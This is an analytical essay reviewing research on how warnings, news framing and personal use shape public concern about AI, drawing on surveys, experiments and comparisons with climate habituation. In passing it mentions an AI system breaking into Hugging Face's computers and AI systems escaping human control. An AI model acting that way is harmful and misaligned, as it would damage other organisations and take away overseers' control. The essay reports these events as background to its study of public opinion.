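They found little support for any of it. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than talk of doom does. Technology executives were powerful before anyone discussed extinction, and other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played down their products' dangers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what we would expect if talk of catastrophe distracted politicians from current problems.

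These examples show that present harms still got attention, but not whether they would have got more without the talk of extinction. Interest in AI ethics could have grown steadily but more slowly than it otherwise would have. One of the paper's authors also works for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute. The paper concedes that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased text from training data could help with current harms but do nothing about existential risk.

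The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once made the distraction argument himself but has since rejected both versions of it, and his change of mind gives his view some weight. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him saying that groups campaigning on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. The institutional version is still much less well tested than the psychological one, and settling it would take records of grants, hearings and laws.

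### Whole articles move people more than single sentences

The length of a message seems to matter a lot. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, researchers showed Americans a single sentence describing AI as either a source of social progress or a Pandora's box that "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one and 58% among people who saw neither. Pictures, including some of menacing film robots, made no difference.

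In May 2024 another team had Americans read a whole mock news article. One version, of 426 words, promised better diagnoses, more efficient work and personal tuition. The other, of 405 words, covered the same topics but described serious errors, unfeeling robots, surveillance and students who never learn to write. A control group read only a brief definition of AI. About 3,000 people then answered on scales from 1 to 7. These are the differences from the control group:

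| Question | Positive article | Negative article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Whether benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

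The negative article had two to three times as much effect as the positive one. It lowered support for developing AI by 11% of the scale's length, but raised the importance people placed on regulation by less than 4%. Many people may have already wanted regulation, which would have left less room for an increase. The negative article also slightly reduced people's trust in science to solve problems.

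The exact numbers are less reliable because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, while people in the control group had no article to read. This left 1,330 people in the control group and 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If impatient people hold different views about AI, the groups were no longer quite comparable. The removals can't easily explain why the negative article had more effect than the positive one, because the same rule applied to both.

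Each participant read only one side. Outside an experiment, someone who reads a frightening article will often come across a reassuring one the same week, and the effects of the two may partly cancel out.

People also seem to be warier of AI than of other new technology, even when the news is good. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) had 1,491 Americans read three short texts about advances in linguistics, medicine and dating. Half were randomly assigned to read about AI advances and half about other scientific ones. Participants trusted the AI advances less, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in dating. They were judging the advances they had just read about, so the result doesn't show that the texts reduced anyone's trust in AI. Some of the gap may also come from the particular examples, since a chatbot that acts as a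 romantic partner would make many people uneasy whatever they thought of AI in general.

### Reading about AI and talking to it

In August 2025, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger ran two German experiments to test whether the tone of an article still matters once people use a chatbot themselves (*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, 2026).

In the first experiment, 862 people read a news article about a chatbot that had given patients better answers than doctors did. Some versions emphasised progress and others emphasised risk. Some also described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, some described it as precise and objective, and some did neither. People trusted AI more after reading a version that emphasised progress, and describing the chatbot as precise and objective increased their trust further.

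In the second, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that again emphasised either progress or risk. They then chatted with a bot about brain–computer interfaces. Some talked to Kai, which had a human avatar and wrote warmly, and others to InfoBot, which had a picture of a computer chip and answered tersely. Here the article's tone affected ratings of the bot only indirectly. The progress version left readers less afraid, and less fearful people rated the bot more favourably. Kai gave people a stronger sense of talking to somebody, which also led to better ratings.

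These experiments can't show whether direct experience weakens the effect of what people have read, because Silva Luna and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to reading or chatting. The two groups also read different articles, and the second article wasn't about the bot they went on to use. The indirect effect is uncertain too, because the researchers chose their sample size to detect direct effects and warned that it was probably too small to detect weak indirect ones. They described the effects overall as modest.

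Their data also show how careless paid survey respondents can be. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer to every question in more than one block. That rule would have removed about three-quarters of the participants in each experiment, so before looking at any results they decided to exclude only people who did this in five or more blocks. Giving the same answer throughout a block isn't always careless, but inattentive readers usually make a text look less effective than it is.

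### Moving a belief and moving someone to act

Most of these experiments measured what people thought. Campaigners care more about what people do, and a message can change people's beliefs without getting many of them to write to a politician.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out which messages would mobilise the public, an aim they state openly. They think public pressure over everyday problems would make AI a bigger political issue and create demand for rules that also reduce the most severe risks.

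In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. In its simplest form, a message's score in such a test is:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

Jobs ranked first among the themes, followed by children, and the three messages about children did consistently well. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, inequality and mental health ranked lower, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

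The ranking is useful to a campaigner who has room for only one message, but it doesn't show that extinction messages fail. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores must average about zero. Some messages would score below zero even if all 18 made people eager to protest, and some would still rank highest if none had any effect. The study didn't include a group that saw no messages, and it didn't measure whether respondents later signed or joined anything.

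Each theme had three messages, so one badly written sentence can also drag down a theme's average. Mental health did poorly mainly because of one sentence about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that sentence, the theme's average was about zero.

The team's own focus groups show why a compelling message may not lead to political action. People cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. On this evidence, a message about jobs might prompt people to retrain but not to contact their legislators.

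Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The threat of nuclear war is a counterexample, because it was just as deadly and still mobilised millions of people. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this happened because audiences in the 1980s had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, extinction messages could become more effective after a serious AI accident, because people would then have something to picture.

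A British trial more directly measured people's willingness to act. In March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective altruism. Extinction was the least mobilising, with a score of 14 out of 100. The post adds that PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew only about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. The trial measured only stated intentions, and the size of a protest may depend more on the organisation's age and budget than on its message. But extinction came last in both this trial and the American message test, which used different methods in different countries.

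Campaigners may be able to combine themes. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moving to the Hugging Face break-in, and finally to future catastrophes. This sequence worked with all four groups. The groups were small and there was no comparison group, so the firm can't say how much the order mattered.

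Emotional tone may also affect beliefs and policy views differently. When researchers showed 1,200 Americans messages about existential risk, a fearful tone raised perceived risk the most. A hopeful tone raised support for regulation more than a fearful one did, partly because it made people think regulation would work. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, perhaps because frightened people want to stop what frightens them.

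Winning support through everyday worries about AI may not lead to rules about its other risks. A parent who joins a campaign to keep chatbots away from children might stop campaigning once that law passes, even though the law might do nothing about systems that escape human control. Trippenbach and colleagues' argument depends on concern about one risk leading to rules about another, and their message test didn't examine whether it does.

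### An evening at Harvard

Longer and more personal contact with the arguments might have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

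About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to stop them. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same estimate both times. Of the 35 who changed theirs, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

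| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the topic before. The answer options were ranges up to 20 points wide, so the averages are approximate. The share who agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

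Kestin and Soares report that the data are 3,734 times more likely if upward moves were more common than downward ones than if the two were equally common. The figure comes from the 35 people who moved:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

So chance is a poor explanation for the rise, but the calculation doesn't show what caused it. With no control group, nobody knows how people would have answered after an hour of waiting or a talk by a sceptic. Some may have felt that a higher number was the expected answer, though the survey was anonymous. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the paper, and Kestin moderated the event, so neither was a neutral judge of it.

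The audience was also unusual, because its members had chosen to attend an event about human extinction. Their average estimate of the risk was already about 50% when they arrived. AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave an average of 16% and a median of 5%, though they weren't asked to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. The event may have worked well because these people were ready to listen, but it may also have had less effect than it would on a typical audience, since people who start at 90% can't raise their estimates much.

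The most interesting result is the difference between newcomers and experts, but the survey asked about earlier familiarity only after the event. People who had just learned a lot might have decided they had known little before, while people who had heard nothing new might have rated themselves experts. This could produce part of the difference even if real knowledge had no effect. Asking the question before the event would have avoided the problem. The expert result also depends on just two people who lowered their estimates.

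A deliberative poll would improve on the event. Organisers invite a random sample of citizens, give them balanced material and access to experts on several sides, and survey them before and after a weekend of discussion. A similar sample that does not attend can serve as the control group.

### Readings that hardly moved AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, ran a similar study of people who work in AI, but assigned the readings at random. Of 111 respondents, 87 reached the questions after the reading. They each read one of four texts: an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why AI is hard to control, an older warning by the software engineer Bill Joy about several technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article that didn't mention extinction. Before and after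 reading, they rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

Concern rose slightly, but not significantly. With about 22 people per text, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Even if each person's change in rating typically differed from the average by just one point on the five-point scale, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be:

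1.96 × √(1/22 + 1/22) ≈ 0.6 points

That is about twice the effect that extinction headlines had on the general public in Hoes and Gilardi's studies, so Field could have missed an effect on experts as large as the one on ordinary Americans.

The Harvard experts said they knew the arguments about existential risk at an expert level. Field's respondents knew machine learning, but 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. If unfamiliarity with the arguments makes people easier to persuade, many of Field's respondents should have changed their views. Field suspected that much of the scepticism among AI experts came from not knowing the research on AI risk, since those who knew least about it were also the least concerned. The weak response to the readings is slight evidence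 against that. Some respondents objected to the substance of the readings, and one complained that a text merely extrapolated from a graph.

### How long the effects last

Field warned that the study couldn't show whether any shift in opinion would last. The Harvard survey couldn't show this either, because it ended with the event, nor could Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which each person took part only once. An effect measured minutes after reading is probably close to its peak, since readers still remember the text well and haven't had time to hear counterarguments.

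The national polls of September 2026 give a rough idea of how warnings affect opinion outside experiments. Most Americans followed that month's warnings, but opinion of AI's effect on society barely moved. In 2024, the mock article clearly changed answers to a similar question. The questions and scales differ too much for an exact comparison, but some of the difference is probably because participants in an experiment read one clear message without distractions, while people following the news also heard others dismiss the warnings.

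## What using AI does to people's worries

People who use AI generally think better of it than people who don't. If using it were what changed their minds, concern should have fallen as use spread. Yet between 2024 and 2026, the share of American adults using chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, according to Gottfried and colleagues, while the share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI stayed at about half. Four explanations seem plausible, and they could all be partly true:

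- People who already like AI start using it first, so their good opinion comes before the use.
- Using AI makes people less afraid of the product, but no less afraid of what it will do to society.
- Using AI shows people what it can do, which makes them worry more about jobs.
- Other events, such as alarming news or a weak job market, worry users and non-users alike.

### How many people use AI

In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, while the share who use it daily grew from 14% to 21%. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues at Pew found that 24% of adults used a chatbot daily and 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Those summaries may help explain why NORC counts more users than Pew does, since someone who only reads them could tell NORC that she uses AI and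 tell Pew that she doesn't use chatbots.

Estimates of AI use at work differ too. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees in February 2026. Half used AI in their job at least a few times a year, but only 13% used it daily. So the "users" in these polls are often people who use AI only occasionally.

### How much difference more users should make

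Average concern depends on how many people use AI and how concerned each group is:

*C* = *uC*ᵤ + (1 − *u*)*C*ₙ

Here *u* is the share of people who use AI, *C*ᵤ is concern among users and *C*ₙ is concern among non-users. If concern stays the same within each group, total concern changes by the rise in use multiplied by the gap in concern between the groups.

NORC's data provide a real gap to use in the formula. NORC asked whether AI would make American society better or worse over the next 20 years. In November 2025, 65% of people who never used AI said worse, compared with 63% of occasional users, 47% of weekly users and 31% of daily users. Weighted by group size, the average for users is about 48%, 17 points below non-users. The same calculation for August gives a gap of 16 points.

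With a gap of 16 points between users and non-users, the 13-point rise in use between April and November should have lowered total concern by about 2.1 points (0.13 × 16). If the gap were 20 points, the drop would be 2.6. Most polls couldn't detect either change. Even if everyone in the country started using AI and came to think like today's users, the share expecting AI to make society worse would fall only from 54% to 48%. A modest increase in worry from any other cause is enough to cancel the effect of wider use.

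If users worry less than non-users, and total concern stays flat while use spreads, average concern must have risen among users, non-users or both. This can happen without anyone becoming more worried. Suppose ten people have worry levels from 1 to 10, and the four least worried use AI. The users average 2.5 and the non-users 7.5. Then the people at 5 and 6 start using it, without changing their minds. The users now average 3.5 and the non-users 8.5, so both averages have risen although nobody's worry has. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. It will appear whenever the least worried people adopt a technology first, so only studies that follow the same people can show whether anyone's opinion changed.

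### Did users like AI before they used it?

The best evidence comes from Denmark. In *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2025), Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues surveyed 5,899 people in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and again in 2024. Both times they asked whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks. By 2024, 20% had used ChatGPT.

| | Benefits greater, 2022 | Benefits greater, 2024 | Risks greater, 2022 | Risks greater, 2024 |
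|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had used ChatGPT by 2024 | 61.5% | 55.7% | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| Had not used it | 35.1% | 29.3% | 3.5% | 6.6% |

In 2024, users were 26.4 points more likely than non-users to think the benefits of AI outweighed the drawbacks. But the gap between these groups was the same in 2022, before any of them could have used ChatGPT. Support then fell by 5.8 points in both groups. This is strong evidence that people who already favour AI adopt it first, and that something other than use made both groups more negative.

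Isaksen and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion because they looked separately at people who had been unsure in 2022. In this group, 29% of those who later used ChatGPT came to see mainly benefits, compared with 14% of those who didn't. The difference remained after they adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes.

Unsure users could have become more favourable even if using ChatGPT had no effect. Survey answers vary from day to day, and people who later tried ChatGPT mostly liked AI already. If one of them answered "don't know" in 2022, there was a good chance that the doubt was temporary and they would answer favourably next time. The gains among unsure users were also outweighed by losses elsewhere, since 29% of users who had been favourable in 2022 no longer were.

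The participants were 65 years old on average, about half had diabetes, and only 13% of the ChatGPT users used it often. Heavy use might change opinions more, especially among younger people.

### Half an hour with ChatGPT

An experiment can avoid the problem that people who adopt AI early may already differ from those who don't. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran one in July 2023 for *Rage Against the Machine?*, with 1,041 working-age British adults. Participants did three office tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and the rest to work without it, then asked everyone about AI.

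People told to use ChatGPT were 5 to 8 points more likely to think AI would benefit people like them and that AI products did more good than harm. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit its use. They were no more afraid of losing their own jobs, but they were more supportive of government training for anyone who wants to improve their skills, perhaps because they expected other workers to struggle.

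Using AI does improve people's opinions of it, at least for a few minutes. The change in views about humanity's future is a problem for the claim that gradual exposure helps society adapt. Getting help with an email is almost no evidence about whether a far more capable system would be dangerous, yet it seems to have reassured some people. If this is common, contact with weaker systems could make people less watchful about stronger ones. The support for training, however, is the kind of response that advocates of gradual exposure hope for.

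The experiment has limits. All participants already had a ChatGPT account, though 23% said they never used it. Participants answered the questions right after the tasks. The chatbot was also far weaker than those of 2026.

The experiment also counts against the idea that using AI makes people less afraid only of the product. A looser claim, that use mostly affects opinions of the product, fits the polls well. NORC found that in November 2025, 80% of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 20% of people who never used it. That 60-point gap is larger than the 34-point gap between the same groups on whether AI will make society worse. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of all adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% thought they hurt it, although far more people in the same survey expected AI to harm society than to benefit it.

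Another experiment suggests that people don't readily connect their own experience with AI to policy questions. In February 2023, researchers hired Americans on an online job platform and told some that an algorithm had chosen their task and others that a staff member had. They also varied whether people got the better-paid task they wanted. About 1,500 people completed the final survey several days later. Having an algorithm choose their task had made people less satisfied and less diligent, but it had no detectable effect on whether they wanted algorithms to decide things like parole or food aid. This was true whether or not the algorithm had given them the task they wanted.

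For the task, some people read short expert comments about AI, while others read ones about fashion. Positive comments about AI did shift opinions slightly, and the shift was still there days later. On this evidence, people learn more about AI policy from what they read than from having an algorithm make a decision about them.

Few studies follow regular users for longer. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) tracked 114 people for over a year and found that they came to feel more dependent on AI, while their average score for positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and for negative attitudes from 3.45 to 3.17. In a three-wave study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants came to see AI as more reliable but became less confident that it kept their data safe. Using AI may not have caused these changes, because opinions may have changed among non-users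 too. But both studies suggest that experience with AI doesn't just make people like it more over time.

### Familiarity and liking

The mere-exposure effect is a well-known psychological reason to expect familiarity to ease worries about AI. In his 1968 paper *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Robert Zajonc showed people made-up words, characters resembling Chinese writing and photographs of strangers' faces, some once or twice and others up to 25 times. People gave more favourable ratings to those they had seen more often, though they had learned nothing about them.

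The mere-exposure effect is a poor guide to opinion about AI for several reasons. Zajonc's words and characters meant nothing to the people who saw them, whereas most people have heard something about AI before they try it. In later experiments, repetition sometimes failed to help, or even backfired, when people disliked something from the start. Robert Bornstein's 1989 review of over 200 experiments also found that the effect is weaker when people see something for longer or become bored with it. Above all, the effect concerns liking, and a person can come to like a chatbot's manner while still expecting it to take her job.

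National trends don't show that familiarity with AI leads to approval either. In 2026, 70% of Americans told Gallup they were somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Familiarity and negative opinions of AI both rose in every age group.

Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel tested people's knowledge of AI, rather than relying on what they said they knew, for their 2025 paper *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. People who knew less were more willing to use AI, although they didn't think it more capable or more ethical. They were more likely to find it magical, and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need a human mind. If that is why they were more willing to use it, teaching people how AI works could make some of them less keen on it. This seems to conflict with NORC's finding that 61% of graduates have some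 trust in AI's information, compared with 41% of people with no more than a high-school education. But graduates tend to have higher incomes and more office work that AI can help with, so their trust may have little to do with understanding the technology.

Exposure does seem to have won people over to driverless taxis. In San Francisco, where they first carried paying passengers in 2022, support for them rose from under half of voters in 2023 to about two-thirds in 2025, according to polls by the local political group GrowSF. Nationally, about six in ten drivers told the motoring organisation AAA in early 2025 that they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, San Franciscans are unusually comfortable with technology, and GrowSF favours the cars. The rise within the city is more informative, though a good safety record or favourable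 news could also have caused it.

Even if familiarity was the cause, the lesson may not apply to advanced AI. People mainly fear that a driverless taxi will crash, and passengers and pedestrians can watch it stop at a crossing hundreds of times, which gives them evidence about that risk. Using a chatbot gives people no such evidence about mass unemployment or loss of human control.

### Workers who use AI more fear more for their jobs

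Worry about jobs may be an exception, because people who use AI at work can see how much of their work it can do. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 25,000 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. By the end of 2025, between 35% and 40% used generative AI at work. Workers who used it put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25% on average, compared with 18% for those who didn't.

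Fear also rose with use. Each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the chance of job loss, even among people of similar background in the same broad occupation. The most fearful users were more likely than others to use AI for programming, mathematics or designing technology, while the least fearful were more likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who use AI to draft text see it as an assistant, while those who watch it do the central part of their job see it as a possible replacement.

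This fits the idea that people learn what AI can do by using it, but worry could also lead people to use AI more. A programmer who fears replacement, for example, may use it for longer hours to keep up with her colleagues. Jobs also differ greatly within broad occupational groups, and people whose work is easiest to automate may use AI more and have better reason to worry.

Gallup's surveys of workers, which question many of the same people repeatedly, offer limited evidence. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis) reports that in most surveys from 2023 to 2026, people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to think new technology was very likely to eliminate their job within five years. Only 3% to 4% of all workers thought this was very likely. The underlying working paper, *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears*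 (Makridis, 2026), estimates that frequent use adds roughly 3 to 13 percentage points to the share who see a risk of displacement, depending on the statistical model.

The link was much weaker among workers who felt respected or thought their employer cared about their wellbeing. Makridis found that this held when he compared the same workers over time. Frequent users seem to judge the threat partly by how they expect their employer to use the technology. This is sensible, because a firm whose workers become faster can give them more interesting work or cut staff.

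The British experiment found no rise in job fears, but participants spent only half an hour using AI on somebody else's email, which is very different from watching it do their own work for months. The two results are compatible if people first notice that AI is useful and only later wonder whether their employer still needs them.

### Why the heaviest users are souring

Adults under 30 are the strongest counterexample to the idea that using AI reassures people. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of them used chatbots in February 2026, the highest share of any age group. They were also the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting AI to harm society and 37% expecting it to harm them personally. The share of under-30s who feel mainly excited about AI fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults’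 worry over AI continues to climb*.

Adults under 30 are gloomier about AI than those aged 30 to 49, but their use of AI can't explain why. Nearly as many of the older group use chatbots (61%), and slightly more use them daily, but only 39% expect AI to harm society. One difference is that 20% of under-30s think chatbots hurt their creativity, compared with 14% of the older group.

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) surveyed more than 1,500 members of Generation Z, aged 14 to 29. About half used AI at least weekly, almost the same share as in 2025. Over that year, however, the share who said AI made them excited fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%. The share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%, while the share who felt anxious stayed at around 42%.

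Frequent users still felt much better about AI than others their age:

| AI makes me feel | Daily users | Never use it |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | 69% | 28% |
| Excited | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 38% | 2% |
| Anxious | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 18% | 59% |

AI use hardly changed, so the spread of AI to less enthusiastic people can't account for much of the worsening of attitudes. Even among young people who use AI daily, excitement fell by 18 points and hope by 11, though anger stayed about the same. Daily users are 22% of the age group, so anger must have risen by about 12 points among everyone else to produce the overall rise of 9 points.

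Some of the lost enthusiasm may come from disappointment with the tools. The share who thought AI could help them work faster fell by 10 points to 56%, and 80% thought that relying on it to finish tasks quickly would probably make learning harder. But people who rarely use AI have had less chance to be disappointed by it, so their anger probably has another cause.

Concern about jobs is an obvious possible reason for young people's growing worry about AI. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026. Among employed members of Generation Z, 48% thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, up from 37% a year before. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), the Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggests that poor prospects for entry-level workers may be driving the generation's anger, and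 points out that its oldest members are the angriest.

One survey doesn't fit this pattern neatly. In Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026), people were asked which was closer to their view, AI's risks to their quality of life or its potential to improve their lives. Among those aged 18 to 24, 60% chose the risks, compared with only 37% of those aged 25 to 34. The older group may worry less because many of them have already started their careers. If concern about entry-level jobs is the cause, young people's anger should depend more on how easily new graduates can find work than on how much young people use chatbots.

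## Why slow change can go unnoticed

If AI grows stronger in steps that are each easy to live with, people may stop reacting to them and be less alert when advanced AI arrives than if it had come all at once. Writers on AI often call this frog boiling, after the fable of a frog that sits in slowly heated water until it dies. Supporters of gradual exposure instead expect each new AI system to prompt a little more attention and adjustment.

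### Habituation, shifting baselines and false reassurance

The fable could describe any of three processes, which need different remedies.

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. A nurse on a busy ward stops noticing the monitors beep, though she still knows that a beep can mean trouble and would look up at an unfamiliar sound.

With a shifting baseline, people compare today with the recent past instead of a fixed point. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this in 1995. Each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and so underestimated a decline that had lasted for generations, an error that old catch records would have corrected.

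False reassurance is the mistake of taking each harmless release as proof that the next will be harmless too. NASA managers made this mistake before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several earlier flights, but those shuttles had all landed safely, so the managers came to accept the damage. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

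### How much an uneventful release proves

Uneventful releases are some evidence of safety, but how much depends on when danger would first show. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is dangerous. She assumes that if it is, each weaker system has a 20% chance of causing a serious accident, and that if it isn't, weaker systems never cause one. After *n* releases without an accident, Bayes' rule gives her:

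P(danger) = 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.5)

Ben also starts at 50%, but he divides it. He gives 25% to the kind of danger Ana has in mind and 25% to a danger that begins only above some level of capability, which no released system has reached. His formula is:

P(danger) = (0.25 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.25) / (0.25 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.75)

| Releases without an accident | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|
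| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% |
| 20 | 1% | 34% |

Ana ends up almost certain that advanced AI is safe. Ben's estimate of the chance that it is dangerous can never fall below one in three, however many releases pass without incident, because a danger that appears only past a threshold would produce the same record as no danger. Both have reasoned correctly from their assumptions, so their disagreement is about how likely a threshold is. If Ben had initially given a threshold only a 2% chance, his estimate could have fallen to about 4%.

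In this model, one serious accident would convince both of them that advanced AI is dangerous. Whether an accident has this effect therefore depends on what people count as serious, and they may disagree about that even after an AI system breaks into another company's computers, as happened at Hugging Face.

### Strange weather becomes ordinary in about five years

Climate change offers the best measurements of how people respond to slow change, because thermometers record how much has changed. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied how long unusual weather stays worth mentioning. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted those about the weather in each county each week. They compared the counts with how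 far that week's temperature was from the county's average for the same week in the 1980s.

Some places and seasons had warmed or cooled much more than others since then, so the researchers could compare a county having its first unusually cold early March with one that had already had several.

People posted more about cold that was unusual for the place and season, but once similar cold had returned for about five years in a row, it no longer drew extra comment. Hot, humid weather seemed to become ordinary even faster, though that estimate was less precise. People based their idea of normal weather on roughly two to eight years earlier, especially the period two to four years earlier.

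People apparently stopped remarking on weather that still made them unhappy. Moore and colleagues checked whether people were commenting less because they had adapted, perhaps by buying warmer coats, by measuring the mood of posts that didn't mention weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts gloomier, and still did so after five to ten years of exposure.

Mood is a narrow measure of adaptation, since air conditioning can save lives without improving anyone's mood. The five-year figure also comes from comparing counties with different weather histories, because the posts covered less than three years, too short a period to follow any one county as it got used to its weather.

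A shifting baseline can hide a very large change. If something grows by *g* a year and people compare today (year *t*) with *L* years ago, the change they perceive is:

*gt* − *g*(*t* − *L*) = *gL*

When people judge a steady change against recent years, it looks equally small every year, however large the total becomes. A town that warms by 0.05°C a year will be 5°C hotter after a century, but residents who compare each year with four years earlier will perceive a rise of only 0.2°C, which ordinary variation easily hides. When the researchers applied their estimated baseline to projections for this century with high greenhouse gas emissions, 26% of years came out colder than people would expect.

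### A lake that froze or didn't

Presenting a slow change differently can make it more noticeable. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the strength of the two trends.

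On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the temperatures rated the effect of climate change on the town at 6.6 on average, while those who saw the lake rated it at 7.5. With records from five real lakes, the averages were 6.7 and 7.8.

A further experiment suggests why. Liu and colleagues asked people whether the data contained a sudden change, and 73% of those who saw the lake graph said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature graph. The researchers had generated both graphs from a steady trend, so neither contained a sudden change. People who thought they saw one also rated the effect of climate change higher.

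The yes-or-no graph therefore works partly by giving people a false impression, which is a drawback for anyone who wants the public to be accurately informed. It also shows 80 years at once, whereas people experience one winter at a time. Residents might get used to an unfrozen lake as quickly as to a mild January.

An AI company could still use the idea honestly. A score that rises from 61% to 68% on a test of hacking skill means little to most people. They would understand much better if the company told them that last year's model couldn't break into a typical office network by itself and this year's can.

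### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI changes much faster than the climate. If people judged it by the same two-to-eight-year window as weather, their baseline in late 2026 would be the AI of 2018 to 2024, mostly before ChatGPT, so today's systems would still look extraordinary. But the window for AI could be much shorter, since people who get a new model every few months may quickly forget what the old ones were like.

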